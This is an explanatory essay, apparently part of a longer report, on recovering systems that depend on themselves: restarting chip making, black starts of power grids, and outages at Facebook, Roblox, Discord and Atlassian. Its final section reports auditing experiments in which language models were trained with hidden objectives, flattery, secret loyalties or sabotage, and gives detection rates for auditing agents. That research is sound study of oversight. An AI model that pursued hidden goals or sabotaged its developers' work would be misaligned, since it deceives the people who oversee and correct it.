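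The factory steps would be harder to repeat. They need very pure silicon, light-sensitive coatings and, for the type of transistor Intel used, a process for depositing another layer of silicon on the wafer. Some of the skill also belonged to individual engineers. The 4004 depended on a circuit called a bootstrap load, which engineers commonly believed Intel's process could not produce without an extra mask. Faggin had found a way to make it without one, and he and his colleagues call the trick essential to the chip's speed and density. A team with the recovered layout could copy it, but a team with only a general textbook might have to rediscover it.

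### Testing a layout that nobody can read

Designers still write down what a chip is supposed to do, and they test the layout against that. Software reads the shapes in the layout, works out which components they connect, and compares the connections with the intended circuit. *Intel's November 15, 1971 product announcement in Electronic News* includes a small example from 2008. The people building a giant replica of the 4004 for Intel's museum wanted to know whether their circuit diagrams matched the original masks, so a volunteer wrote software to extract the connections from the masks and check them against the diagrams.

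After manufacture, testing machines feed signals into the real chip and compare its responses with the expected ones. The tests cover only the conditions people think to try. Faggin had working 4004s in early 1971, but some occasionally failed when he went on to test them at high temperatures.

The checking software runs on chips, so the loop is epistemic as well as operational. A fault in today's processors could make the software miss the same fault in tomorrow's. But engineers can run the software on another manufacturer's processors, and anyone can check a multiplication on paper. Though chip designers can't follow most of the layout, they can predict what the chip should do and correct it when it does something else. The staff of the minister with the unreadable rulebook can't test its rules this way, because nobody has written down, separately from the AI, what a correct decision on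 a claim would be.

### The shortage that reached the toolmakers

The chip-making loop came closest to acting on itself in 2021 and 2022. Demand for electronics had jumped during the Covid pandemic, and chip makers ordered more machines to raise their output. The companies that built those machines then had trouble getting chips for them. Taiwan News, citing the newspaper *Nikkei*, and Fitch (2022), in *Global Chip Shortage’s Latest Worry*, give waiting times for equipment that fit roughly with SEMI's:

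| When | Wait for chip-making equipment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 to 4 months on average | Taiwan News |
| 2020 | 3 to 6 months | SEMI |
| Early 2021 | 10 months on average | SEMI |
| July 2021 | 14 months on average | SEMI |
| 2022 | Up to 18 months | Taiwan News |
| May 2022 | 2 to 3 years in some cases | Fitch |

The later figures are worst cases, so they overstate how fast the typical wait was growing. Waits grew because toolmakers were short of lenses, valves, pumps and engineering plastics as well as chips, and had far more orders than usual. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, told analysts in April 2022 that customers that year wanted about 600 of its deep-ultraviolet machines, the older of its two main types. It could supply around 60% of them, even with its factories at full capacity.

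The clearest evidence that a lack of chips held up the machines comes from Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker. According to Electronic Design's *Applied Materials Says Chip Scarcity Is Hitting Its Chip-Making Tools* (2021), the shortage delayed $300 million of the company's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2021, equal to about 5% of the $6.12 billion it brought in. Only 10 of the thousands of electronic components in its machines caused the delay. Its suppliers were struggling to find analogue, power and logic chips for industrial controllers, and the scarce chips were mostly older types.

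Postponed revenue is an imperfect measure of delay. Optics & Photonics News' *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders* (2022) reports that around €2.8 billion of ASML's revenue might slip out of 2022, partly because of supply problems and partly because ASML was shipping machines early. A customer could start using such a machine up to a month sooner, but ASML had to wait longer to count the sale. Lam Research, another toolmaker, shipped some machines before it had all the parts. Its finance chief said in the *LRCX Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that supplies had improved and the company was sending customers many of the critical parts they were still owed.

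A story about washing machines became the best-known sign of the shortage. On the April 2022 call, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that the week before he had met an executive of a very large industrial conglomerate that was buying washing machines and ripping out the chips to use in its own industrial modules (transcript in ASML, 2022). ASML was not the buyer, although retellings can leave that impression. Wennink called the story an anecdote. He did not name the conglomerate, as The Star's *Chip-starved firms are scavenging silicon from washing machines* (2022) also notes. The story shows that a manufacturer could find usable chips in ordinary appliances when its normal suppliers had none, but it doesn't show that the modules went into chip-making equipment.

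SEMI argued that chip makers should serve toolmakers first, because their machines need few chips and help to produce many. It estimated that equipment makers use far less than 1% of the world's chips. A machine for testing FPGAs contains about 80 of them and can test 320,000 a year, so it tests as many as it contains in a little over two hours. SEMI speaks for companies that would benefit from priority, and a tester only checks chips that other machines have made. But even if SEMI's figures are ten times too generous, a running machine soon helps to produce as many chips as it contains, though building the machine takes longer.

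Some chip makers accepted the argument. Ganesh Moorthy, who ran the microcontroller maker Microchip, told Fitch that any part holding up an equipment maker went "right to the top of our priority list".

### Falling demand ended the shortage

The average wait for a chip fell from 27.1 weeks in May 2022 to 25.5 weeks in October, according to figures in fDi Intelligence (2022). (The article prints "days", apparently by mistake, since Fitch puts the April 2022 average at more than six months.) Christopher Rolland, an analyst whose firm compiled the figures, attributed the fall mainly to lower demand and less to increased supply. The big new factories had made little difference, since most would not open until 2023 or later. By January 2023 Lam was describing a much weaker market and planning to cut about 1,300 jobs. Chip makers soon had an unprecedented oversupply of commodity chips, according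 to Fox Business' *Semiconductor supply glut improving; demand outside AI is low* (2023).

Toolmakers got through the crisis mainly because their customers wanted fewer machines, not because they escaped the loop. Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* found that waits for FPGAs and microcontrollers, which toolmakers depend on, were still long when most other types of chip had become easier to get. It is hard to say how long the shortage of chips for tools would have lasted if demand had kept rising.

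Even at its worst, the loop slowed the growth of chip production but did not reduce it. Sales of chip-making equipment reached a new high in 2021, according to TechInsights' *2021 Top Semiconductor Equipment Suppliers*. In *Was the 2021 chip shortage real?*, Hutcheson calculates that the industry raised its output by a third between 2019 and 2022. Hutcheson accepts that some buyers ran short but doubts that there was a worldwide shortage, given how quickly a glut followed. Existing factories kept working because their machines already had the chips they needed. The loop affected only companies that wanted more machines or spare parts for old ones.

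### Chips from a garage

In 2018 Sam Zeloof, a high-school student in New Jersey, made a working amplifier chip with six transistors in his garage. Three years later he made the Z2, a chip with 100 transistors in a ten-by-ten grid. Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021) gives the same count. Some headlines, including PC Perspective's *At 22 Sam Zeloof Has Hand Built A 1200 Transistor Chip* (2022), give a larger figure, which includes twelve copies of the Z2 on one piece of silicon. The Z2 is a test pattern for the manufacturing process and cannot compute anything, but its transistors are of the same general type as the 4004's.

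Zeloof told IEEE Spectrum, in *The High School Student Who’s Building His Own Integrated Circuits*, that he learned how to make chips from old books and patents because newer books describe processes that need very expensive equipment. He also watched videos by Jeri Ellsworth, who had made transistors at home. He bought broken laboratory equipment on eBay and repaired it. According to PC Perspective, a friend found a broken electron microscope, which took about $1,000 and a lot of time to fix. His *Second IC* lists the other equipment for the Z2 as a hotplate, a tube furnace, a lithography apparatus, an ordinary microscope and a vacuum chamber for depositing metal. One of his acids came from rust-stain remover.

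Zeloof's seeds were therefore published knowledge, second-hand machines and factory-made wafers. Depositing the silicon layer that forms the transistors' gates normally requires silane, a toxic and explosive gas. He avoided it by buying 25 wafers on eBay for $45 that already had that layer and the delicate insulating film beneath it. A modern factory had purified the silicon and done the most dangerous step for him. He drew the layout in Photoshop. Before the Z2, he had adapted his electron microscope to draw patterns with its beam, and the controller he built for it contained a programmable logic chip, so the garage had a small version of the industry's loop of using chips to make chips.

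His results also show how far a few good transistors are from a processor. Of the first 15 chips, he knew of one that worked completely. If each transistor works with probability p, and failures are independent, a chip with n transistors works with probability pⁿ. For the Z2,

p¹⁰⁰ = 1/15, so p ≈ 0.973

which means that about 2.7% of transistors fail. With the same failure rate, the chance of making a working chip with the 4004's 2,300 transistors would be about one in 10²⁷. To get one good chip in 15, Zeloof would have to cut the failure rate to about 0.12%, or 23 times lower. The calculation is rough. He had not tested every chip thoroughly, and at least two others had about 80% of their transistors working, which suggests that failures come in clusters. Clustering would make a large chip somewhat less hopeless. Still, the gap between a garage and Intel in 1971 was mostly one of cleanliness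 and repeatability, and Zeloof says himself that his impure chemicals and lack of a clean room reduced both.

### China without the leading supplier

China faces a partial loss on a national scale, because its factories have plenty of chips but governments have restricted which chip-making machines they can buy. In October 2022 the United States limited sales to China of certain chip-making equipment, parts and services. Lam expected the rules to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported in January that ASML would soon be part of further American efforts to restrain the Chinese industry. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling China its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns.

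A Chinese effort to replace those machines would have a much better starting point than Zeloof had. ASML said in 2022 that its Chinese customers were putting the lithography machines they bought into production rather than stockpiling them. Their factories therefore had older machines that engineers could run and study, and staff with years of experience. Much of the physics is in published papers and patents.

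The missing knowledge is probably hard to write down. SemiWiki's *ASML great QTR but supply chain will limit acceleration* says that EUV lithography took more than 30 years of worldwide effort. It adds that production was once limited partly because too few young Germans wanted to spend years as apprentices learning to polish lens glass. Manufacturers have since automated much of that work. A country cut off from the lens makers would have to develop either the skill or the automation itself, however many chips it had.

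Sales restrictions show what China has lost access to, but not how far its own lithography has come. If China succeeds in developing advanced lithography itself, that would be strong evidence that older machines and experienced people are enough to start advanced chip making. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a team with all the chips it wanted might still lack the skill to make the lenses, which is a different obstacle from needing chips to make chips.

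### How advanced the first chips must be

The chips that toolmakers were short of in 2021 were mostly old designs. Wennink said that much of the demand he saw was for chip technology 15 to 25 years old. A factory that makes chips of that age can therefore supply many of the chips for its own machines, and a stock of salvaged controllers might be enough to build the first few machines.

SEMI's inspection machines are the best evidence that advanced factories need advanced chips, since each contains about 100 high-performance processors. Design software for a chip with billions of transistors also needs a great deal of computing power, but a slower processor can usually do the same calculation if it has enough memory and people are willing to wait, as Camlboot's makers were with their very slow interpreter. Slowing down is harder for a factory that has to inspect thousands of wafers than for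 a design team that can wait a month for a result, though the factory could use more machines or inspect fewer wafers and accept more faulty chips.

A restart would therefore probably happen in stages, with old chips running machines good enough to make slightly better chips, which would then run better machines. The industry took about half a century to get from the 4004 to the M1 Max. People doing it again would know which methods had worked and could skip many failures, but they would still have to build a series of factories, each of which would need money and trained staff.

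Nobody has attempted such a restart from nothing. During the shortage the world's factories kept running, Zeloof could order wafers from eBay, and Chinese engineers design their machines on modern computers. A serious attempt would have to ban chips from the whole process, including the furnace thermostat and the balance that weighs the chemicals. The 4004 would be a sensible target because its layout and its designers' account survive. The team would also have to decide whether it could buy its silicon, since the companies that purify silicon use chips to control their furnaces.

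## Power grids and networks that failed along with their repair tools

Existing chip factories kept running through the shortage, but when a power grid fails completely, the power stations that could restart it lose their own electricity supply. Similarly, when a company's computer network fails, the tools for repairing it can fail too. Investigators and companies have published detailed accounts of several such failures, so if circular dependence has ever stopped a recovery, these accounts are a likely place to find an example.

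### Starting a grid without a grid

A large power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate any. It normally takes this electricity from the grid, so after a total blackout it is in an operational loop. Operators escape by means of a black start, which relies on generators that can start without power from outside. CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025) describes the process as a stepwise expansion from small, self-sufficient units to the whole grid. In outline, the operators:

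1. start a unit that needs no outside supply, such as a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator;
2. connect it to a dead transmission line, so that the line carries power to a larger station;
3. use that power to start the larger station;
4. reconnect customers a few at a time, so that demand never runs far ahead of supply;
5. join the resulting "island" to others that they have started elsewhere.

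This is an example of the restart rule, but the rule leaves out the balance between supply and demand. An imbalance can undo a restart that has begun well.

All the generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the supply, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the stations produce, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, and they slow down. If E is the energy in the machines, f the frequency and ΔP the shortfall in power, the frequency begins to fall each second by

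f × ΔP / 2E

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the American energy regulator FERC and NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, states that the energy in the spinning machines of the Texas grid ranged from 254 to 349 gigawatt-seconds during the cold spell. At 300 gigawatt-seconds, a sudden 5-megawatt (MW) rise in demand would lower the frequency by only 0.0005 hertz in the first second. A newly started island in Europe might have just 0.5 gigawatt-seconds, so the same rise would lower its frequency by 0.25 hertz, and a 30 MW rise would lower it by 1.5 hertz. Unless the power station raised its output very quickly, it would disconnect itself within a few seconds to protect its machinery, and the island would lose power.

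Operators therefore reconnect customers in small steps at first. When they restarted the Portuguese grid in 2025, they used steps of about 5 MW, then 10 MW and later 30 MW, according to the research institute INESC TEC.

Cuba's national grid collapsed in October 2024, and it collapsed again more than once while operators were restoring it. Cuba has no neighbouring grid to draw on, so they had to start from generators within the country. Power did return, but the repeated collapses delayed it.

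### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. Excessive voltage in Spain made generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher still. Within half a minute, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too, according to ENTSO-E's slides for the final report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

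That separation protected the rest of Europe and left Spain with live grids next door in France and Morocco. ENTSO-E partly credited hydroelectric plants and the links with those two countries for restoring power to the first areas, in a statement published on the day of the blackout, *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025).

| Time (Spanish) | Stage of the recovery |
|---|---|
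| 12:44 | First line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | Link with Morocco is live again |
| By 13:30 | Spanish hydroelectric plants begin their black starts |
| 15:30 | Eight separate islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | First black-start station in Portugal starts |
| 17:26 | Second black-start station in Portugal starts |
| 18:36 | A line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
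| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand has power |

The times for the reopened lines and the first plants are less reliable than the others because they come from Sizzltek's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The number of islands and the completion times come from Power Peak Digest's summary of the expert panel's factual report. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), confirms the 04:00 figure and provides the 07:00 figure.

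Spain had power from France 11 minutes after the collapse. Portugal borders only Spain, so it had no live neighbour and had to restart from its own power stations. The Portuguese grid operator, REN, reported that day in *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) that these were a hydroelectric station at Castelo de Bode and a thermal station at Tapada do Outeiro. It took more than three and a half hours to get the first of them running. Portugal still finished before Spain, which has a much larger grid. Power from France let Spain start almost at once, but it did little to shorten the time needed to restore the whole grid.

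heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a news summary of the final report, says that units meant for a black start sometimes did not start, and that several local network operators and large users had trouble communicating. Power Peak Digest adds that certain lines tripped repeatedly. The panel's remedies include compulsory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a station's voltage control or protection equipment, according to Digital Substation. This seems a modest request, since a station may go decades without having to restart a grid, and without a test nobody finds out whether it can until there is a blackout.

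### Texas, February 2021

The circular dependence was tighter in Texas than in Spain. Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and much of the equipment that produces and processes the gas runs on electricity. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled equipment in both the gas and power systems. The operators at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had to cut off customers to keep the grid running, and some of those customers were gas facilities. Less gas then reached the power stations, which made further cuts more likely.

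FERC and NERC found that the power cuts ERCOT ordered "partially contributed" to the fall in gas production. Most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect from deliberate cuts. Storm damage was also cutting off gas facilities at the time, so nobody knows how much gas the state lost because of ERCOT's orders. Frozen equipment would have caused a serious shortage even if the ordered cuts had not reduced gas production.

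The grid came closest to total collapse early on 15 February, when stations were failing faster than operators could reduce demand. At 1:51 a.m. the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on protective switches at power stations. If the timer had run out, stations producing about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the state's output at the time, would have disconnected, and the whole grid could have blacked out. The operators ordered larger cuts in demand, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

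Grid operators had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW by shortly after 2:00 a.m., and the total peaked at 20,000 MW that evening. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, and FERC and NERC link most of the deaths to the power cuts.

If the grid had collapsed, Texas would have needed its black-start units. It had 28, all with gas as their main fuel. Just before the frequency crossed the limit, six were fully or partly out of service, which removed 14% of black-start capacity. At some point during the cold spell, 82% of the units broke down, lost output or failed to start. Some could burn oil instead of gas, but these accounted for about three-quarters of the black-start output that the report lists as lost to fuel problems. A second fuel helps a restart only if there is enough in the tank and the unit can switch to it. FERC and NERC proposed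 studying whether to require tests of fuel switching every season.

Texas also had no neighbour like France. Its links to other grids could carry only about 1,220 MW and did not synchronise it with them. The American grid at the other end of the larger link was also cutting off customers that week and at times reduced its exports to Texas. The report raises the possibility that ERCOT might be unable to restart its grid in a similar event, given how many black-start and gas-fired units were unavailable at the same time.

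That is the closest any of these cases comes to a blocked recovery, but recovery might still have been possible. Most of the black-start capacity was available at the most dangerous moment, and pipelines and storage sites would still have held some gas. Operators would have had to get power to the gas equipment before that gas ran low. Even if they had failed, frozen wells and valves would have thawed within days or weeks and could have supplied gas for a later attempt. The more likely result was a long delay, with millions of people in unheated homes and power returning too late to help many of them.

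FERC and NERC warn against exempting too many gas facilities from power cuts. Operators cannot switch off a protected circuit in an emergency, so the remaining customers bear more of the cuts, and the cuts become harder to rotate. A useful list of protected facilities includes only those whose loss would leave a power station without fuel, and gas and grid experts have to work together to draw it up.

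### Facebook's locked data centres

Computer networks can have the same problem on a smaller scale, because engineers usually repair a network by connecting to it. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook ran a command meant to check spare capacity on its backbone, the private network between its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. According to Facebook (2021), an auditing tool should have stopped the command but had a bug.

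A safety feature made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, announce their location to the rest of the internet. A server that cannot reach a data centre treats its own connection as faulty and stops announcing itself. This works well when a single site has a problem, but when the backbone went down, the servers at every site stopped announcing themselves at once. No one outside could find them, although they were still running.

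Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the ordinary network or the separate one they kept for emergencies. Many of their tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they relied on DNS. So Facebook sent people to the data centres. They were slow to get started because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment inside is hard to alter, even with physical access.

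Door badges probably failed at some Facebook buildings during the outage, but it is uncertain whether that delayed the repair. In a popular version of the story, employees couldn't get in because their badges depended on the failed network. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* repeats accounts that employees gave to the *New York Times*, including one that security engineers could not enter server areas. However, SFist's *Facebook Employee ID Badges Weren't Even Working* (2021) mentions message-board posts, apparently from staff, saying their badges worked. Facebook's account does not mention badges and attributes the delay to deliberate security measures.

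The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM. Once the backbone was working, engineers faced a balancing problem similar to the grid operators'. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline on purpose. Google and other large internet companies also use such drills to find weaknesses before they cause accidents. Facebook's drills had made the restart safer, but none had simulated losing the entire backbone, so they had not exposed the loop.

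Facebook ended the outage by relying on people who were authorized to work on the machines in person. Its security measures slowed them down, but Facebook argues that better protection on ordinary days is worth the delay. Emergency access that engineers can use quickly may also be quick for an intruder to use. An institution that keeps an old AI model or a manual override for recovery would face the same trade-off.

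### Roblox without its monitoring

Facebook's engineers soon had a good idea of what had happened and spent most of their effort getting access. Roblox, an online gaming company, had a much longer outage that same month. Its engineers had access to their servers throughout but did not know what was wrong with them. They were closer to the minister who has all the agency's computers but no explanation of what they do.

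Roblox ran on more than 18,000 servers. Programs on these servers found one another through Consul, a directory made by HashiCorp. When Consul slowed down, programs could no longer find each other. Two other essential systems that relied on Consul also failed: the one that assigned programs to machines, and the one that supplied the passwords and keys programs use to identify themselves. The monitoring that engineers would normally have used to diagnose the problem also depended on Consul.

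Roblox (2022) puts the outage at 73 hours. Engineers noticed the first symptoms at 1:37 p.m. on 28 October 2021, and all players had access again at 4:45 p.m. on 31 October, about 75 hours later, so the company must be counting from a little later on the first afternoon.

The engineers were not completely blind. They could still see how long Consul took to save a piece of data, which had risen from a typical 0.3 seconds or less to about 2 seconds. This told them whether a repair had worked but not what to repair. For a day and a half they worked by guessing a cause, changing something and watching the number:

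| Suspected cause | What the engineers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware | Replaced one of Consul's machines | Consul stayed slow |
| Too much traffic | Moved Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores | Consul stayed slow |
| Bad internal data | Restored a copy saved a few hours earlier | It improved, then slowed again |
| Too many programs reconnecting | Switched off all non-essential use of Consul | It improved, then slowed again hours later |
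| Too many processor cores | Returned to machines like the old ones | No improvement |

The engineers did learn from the failures. Before restoring the saved copy, for instance, they blocked all connections to Consul. It ran well until they removed the block, so the problem had to involve the load from Roblox's own programs, which continued even with no players online. But each experiment took hours, and the more powerful machines may have made the problem worse.

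The engineers made progress when they stopped testing Consul from outside and looked at what its processors were doing. They read its debugging logs and used general-purpose tools that measure activity on a single machine. These tools worked without Consul, so they were not part of the circular dependence. They showed that the processors were spending most of their time waiting for one another inside the code for "streaming", a newer method of sending out updates. Roblox had extended streaming to its traffic-routing service the day before the outage. It had run well for a day, so nobody had much reason to suspect it. Finding the cause had taken 50 hours. The engineers turned streaming off, and by 3:51 p.m. on 30 October the delay was back to 0.3 seconds.

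Some of Consul's machines were still slow whenever they were leader, the machine that coordinates the others. The engineers did not know why, so they stopped those machines from staying leader. HashiCorp found the cause over the following days. The database that held Consul's log also recorded which parts of its file were free for reuse. That record had grown to 7.8 megabytes, and the database was rewriting all of it for every 16 kilobytes of new data, nearly 500 times as much as it needed to save.

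So people regained control of this part of the system before they understood it, as the minister might by capping refusals. This worked because they could recognise a bad leader by its delay, and replacing a leader was harmless.

Restarting the rest of Roblox took another day. The company's tool for installing its caches, which hold copies of frequently used data, could adjust a large running system but had trouble building one from nothing. The data engineers had restored on the second day also contained incorrect scheduling information. Engineers then let players back in about 10% at a time, checking the system after each step.

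It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the loop. Roblox writes that the loss of monitoring "severely hampered" the engineers, but it blames the length of the outage largely on the difficulty of finding two mostly unrelated faults deep inside Consul. HashiCorp had not seen the streaming fault in tests at a similar scale. After the outage, Roblox made its monitoring independent of the systems it covers and extended it to show more of what happens inside Consul and its database. The extension suggests that the original monitoring might not have shown the engineers everything they needed, even if it had been working.

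### Discord's voice service

A more recent circular dependency disabled voice calls on Discord on 25 March 2026. According to InfoQ's *Discord Reveals How a Hidden Circular Dependency Triggered Its March Voice Outage*, which summarises the company's post-mortem, a change in one part of the voice system had created an unnoticed dependency. When one service weakened under load, it impaired the services that should have helped it recover. Each service had its own backups, but Discord had designed the system on the assumption that components would fail separately.

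The loop blocked the system's automatic recovery, a much weaker effect than blocking recovery by people. Discord's text messaging mostly kept working, and the company later broke the loop and separated the components of its voice system more fully. InfoQ compares the case with GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, whose engineers found that their tools for installing fixes could depend on the services that needed fixing. GitHub now uses operating system controls to prevent such dependencies.

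### Removing the loops at Atlassian

Redundancy did not help at Discord because nobody could see the loop until the service failed. Atlassian, the company behind the project-management software Jira, spent four years finding and removing loops in its cloud platform. One from 2021 would have met the strictest definition of a blocked recovery. A system called Micros installed most of the company's software, including Artifactory, but it depended on Artifactory for the packages it installed. By Atlassian's account, nobody could have recovered either system if both had gone down together, although its engineers might well have improvised something.

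Atlassian began the programme by asking hundreds of service owners what each of their services needed in order to be installed and to keep running. It separated hard dependencies, such as authentication, from soft ones, such as logging, which a service can run without for a while. The answers showed so many overlapping dependency loops that the team gave up on untangling them one at a time. It decided to plan for a complete loss of the platform, reasoning that anyone who could recover from that could recover from anything smaller.

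The new design puts every service in a numbered layer, with Amazon's cloud at the bottom and products such as Jira at the top. A service may have hard dependencies only on lower layers. If L stands for a service's layer number,

x needs y only if L(y) < L(x)

Each dependency then leads to a smaller number, so following them from any service can never lead back to it. Hard dependencies therefore cannot form operational loops, and engineers can read the restart path off the diagram from the bottom up.

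In March 2023, 40 people from 26 Atlassian teams spent eight hours talking through the recovery of the whole platform, work they estimated would take six and a half days. Such exercises found problems that are easy to overlook in normal operation. For example, the networking team kept the code for rebuilding the network in code-storage systems many layers higher, which needed the network to work. Atlassian began copying critical code to a simple store in the bottom layer.

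Breaking the loop between Micros and Artifactory took six months. The engineers moved Artifactory onto Kubernetes, a separate system for running software, so that Kubernetes could restore Artifactory and Artifactory could then help restore Micros. They also built a simpler installer for the most important services and moved Micros onto it, finishing in July 2025.

Most of the replacements in this method are in use every day, a practice other institutions could copy. Atlassian considered keeping special tools for emergencies but largely decided against it, because a tool that people use daily is one they know works. The black-start units in Texas show what can go wrong with equipment kept for emergencies. Atlassian made an exception for an emergency logging system, which is almost idle but receives a little data from automatic tests to confirm that it works. It lets engineers see the lowest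 layers when the usual logging system is down, which could also have helped Roblox.

Atlassian reports that it removed hundreds of circular dependencies, but it has not published a test of shutting down and restarting the entire live platform, so the best evidence that it could recover is indirect. When the company built a separate cloud for government customers, it had to create the whole platform from nothing, using the new installer and the dependency data to decide what to build first. That was a real restart, but no customers were waiting and there was no damaged data to repair. The company expects new loops to appear, so it now updates its map of dependencies from records of network traffic. This corrects a weakness of the original survey, which could include only the dependencies that people remembered.

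### Delays, near misses and missing cases

None of these loops permanently prevented recovery.

| Case | Outcome | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 2024 | Delayed by repeated collapses | Generators within the country |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Delayed by most of a day | Self-starting stations, and power from France and Morocco |
| Texas, 2021 | Total collapse avoided, supply delayed by days | Stations that operators kept running by cutting demand |
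| Facebook, 2021 | Delayed by hours | Engineers inside the data centres |
| Roblox, 2021 | Delayed by days | Tools that did not need Consul, and HashiCorp's engineers |
| Discord, 2026 | Automatic recovery blocked, service delayed | Probably Discord's engineers |
| Atlassian, from 2021 | Avoided by removing the loop | Kubernetes and Amazon's cloud |

These results are encouraging for the operational side of the AI argument, but people had understood all of these systems before they failed. Grid operators knew which stations could start alone and in what order to connect the rest. Roblox could ask the company that wrote Consul, whose engineers could explain why streaming slowed down under that load. Both also knew what they had to restore, a frequency of 50 hertz for the grid and a delay of 0.3 seconds for Roblox. The minister has no such number, and no company to call for an explanation of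 the rules. Roblox's engineers could no longer monitor a system that other people still understood, which is a much easier problem than recovering an understanding that nobody has.

The sample is also biased towards recoveries. A company usually writes a post-mortem to reassure its customers after it has repaired the fault. If it never gets the system running again, it can buy a different one or close, and either way its engineers have little reason to write about the failed recovery. The bias is weaker for official investigations. European law, for example, required a report on the Iberian blackout regardless of how well the restart went. But reports on grid failures still tend to describe recoveries, because a country cannot do without a grid and people keep trying until it works.

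## Experiments in which AI systems explain AI systems

Roblox could call the company that wrote Consul for help, but the developers of a large language model cannot explain in detail how it arrives at an answer. Researchers have started using language models to study other language models. Their experiments test step 3 of the argument, that only the same AI or a relative of it could do the analysis, and step 4, that its report would not amount to independent understanding.

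### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

A language model contains many neurons, simple units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every piece of text the model reads. Researchers used to study neurons by hand, looking at the passages that produced high activations and guessing what they had in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave this work to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. It wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The Decoder summarises the procedure in three steps, which come to this:

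1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with one neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "words about the weather".
2. GPT-4 predicts what activations a neuron fitting that explanation would produce.
3. A comparison of the predicted activations with the real ones gives the explanation its score.

Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI, most of these neurons were not very interesting, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The method also worked less well on larger models.

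GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and made the predictions that determined their scores. This is less circular than Roxanne's test of her petrol gauge, because the predictions were compared with real activations from running GPT-2. A wrong explanation would usually lead to wrong predictions and a low score, and most scores were low. But GPT-4 could have written a vague explanation and then interpreted it as intended, so an explanation that would mislead a person could still score well. The team partly guarded against this by also paying contractors to write and score explanations.

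In 2023, people wrote better explanations of neurons than GPT-4 did, so the reason to use AI was the number of neurons to explain. If a person needed ten minutes for each one, explaining all of GPT-2's neurons would take about 51,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Thirty people could finish in a year, but today's largest models are far bigger.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's explanations. The first checked whether a neuron responded to all texts that referred to the concept in its explanation, and only to those. The second checked whether the neuron carried that concept in the model's processing. Even the most confident explanations were faulty.

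OpenAI had warned that its explanations covered only the text that activated a neuron, not what the neuron did next. A neuron that responds to full stops, for example, might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Someone who knew only that it responded to full stops could not predict what would happen if they switched it off.

### Flaws that researchers planted

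Newer methods look for patterns across many neurons, and some use a language model trained to answer questions about a network's activations. The best evidence of how useful these methods were by 2026 comes from tests in which researchers already knew what there was to find. In an early test, described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who had not been told about it to investigate. Planted flaws, like the known pulses in the gravitational-wave experiments, let people count how often an auditor finds a flaw that is there.

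Later experiments gave the investigation to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested several of them in July 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty. Its agent questions a model and submits up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any is right. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used five versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, though not to hide it.

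| Experiment | Who investigated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | One agent, in a single run | Found the planted goal 13% of the time |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The same agent, with many runs pooled | Found the planted goal 42% of the time |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Another agent, holding hundreds of conversations in parallel | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | An agent that could only converse with the model | Succeeded about 37% of the time |
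| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | The same agent with the best tools | Succeeded more than 50% of the time |
| Treutlein and colleagues, 2026 | An agent alone | Exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
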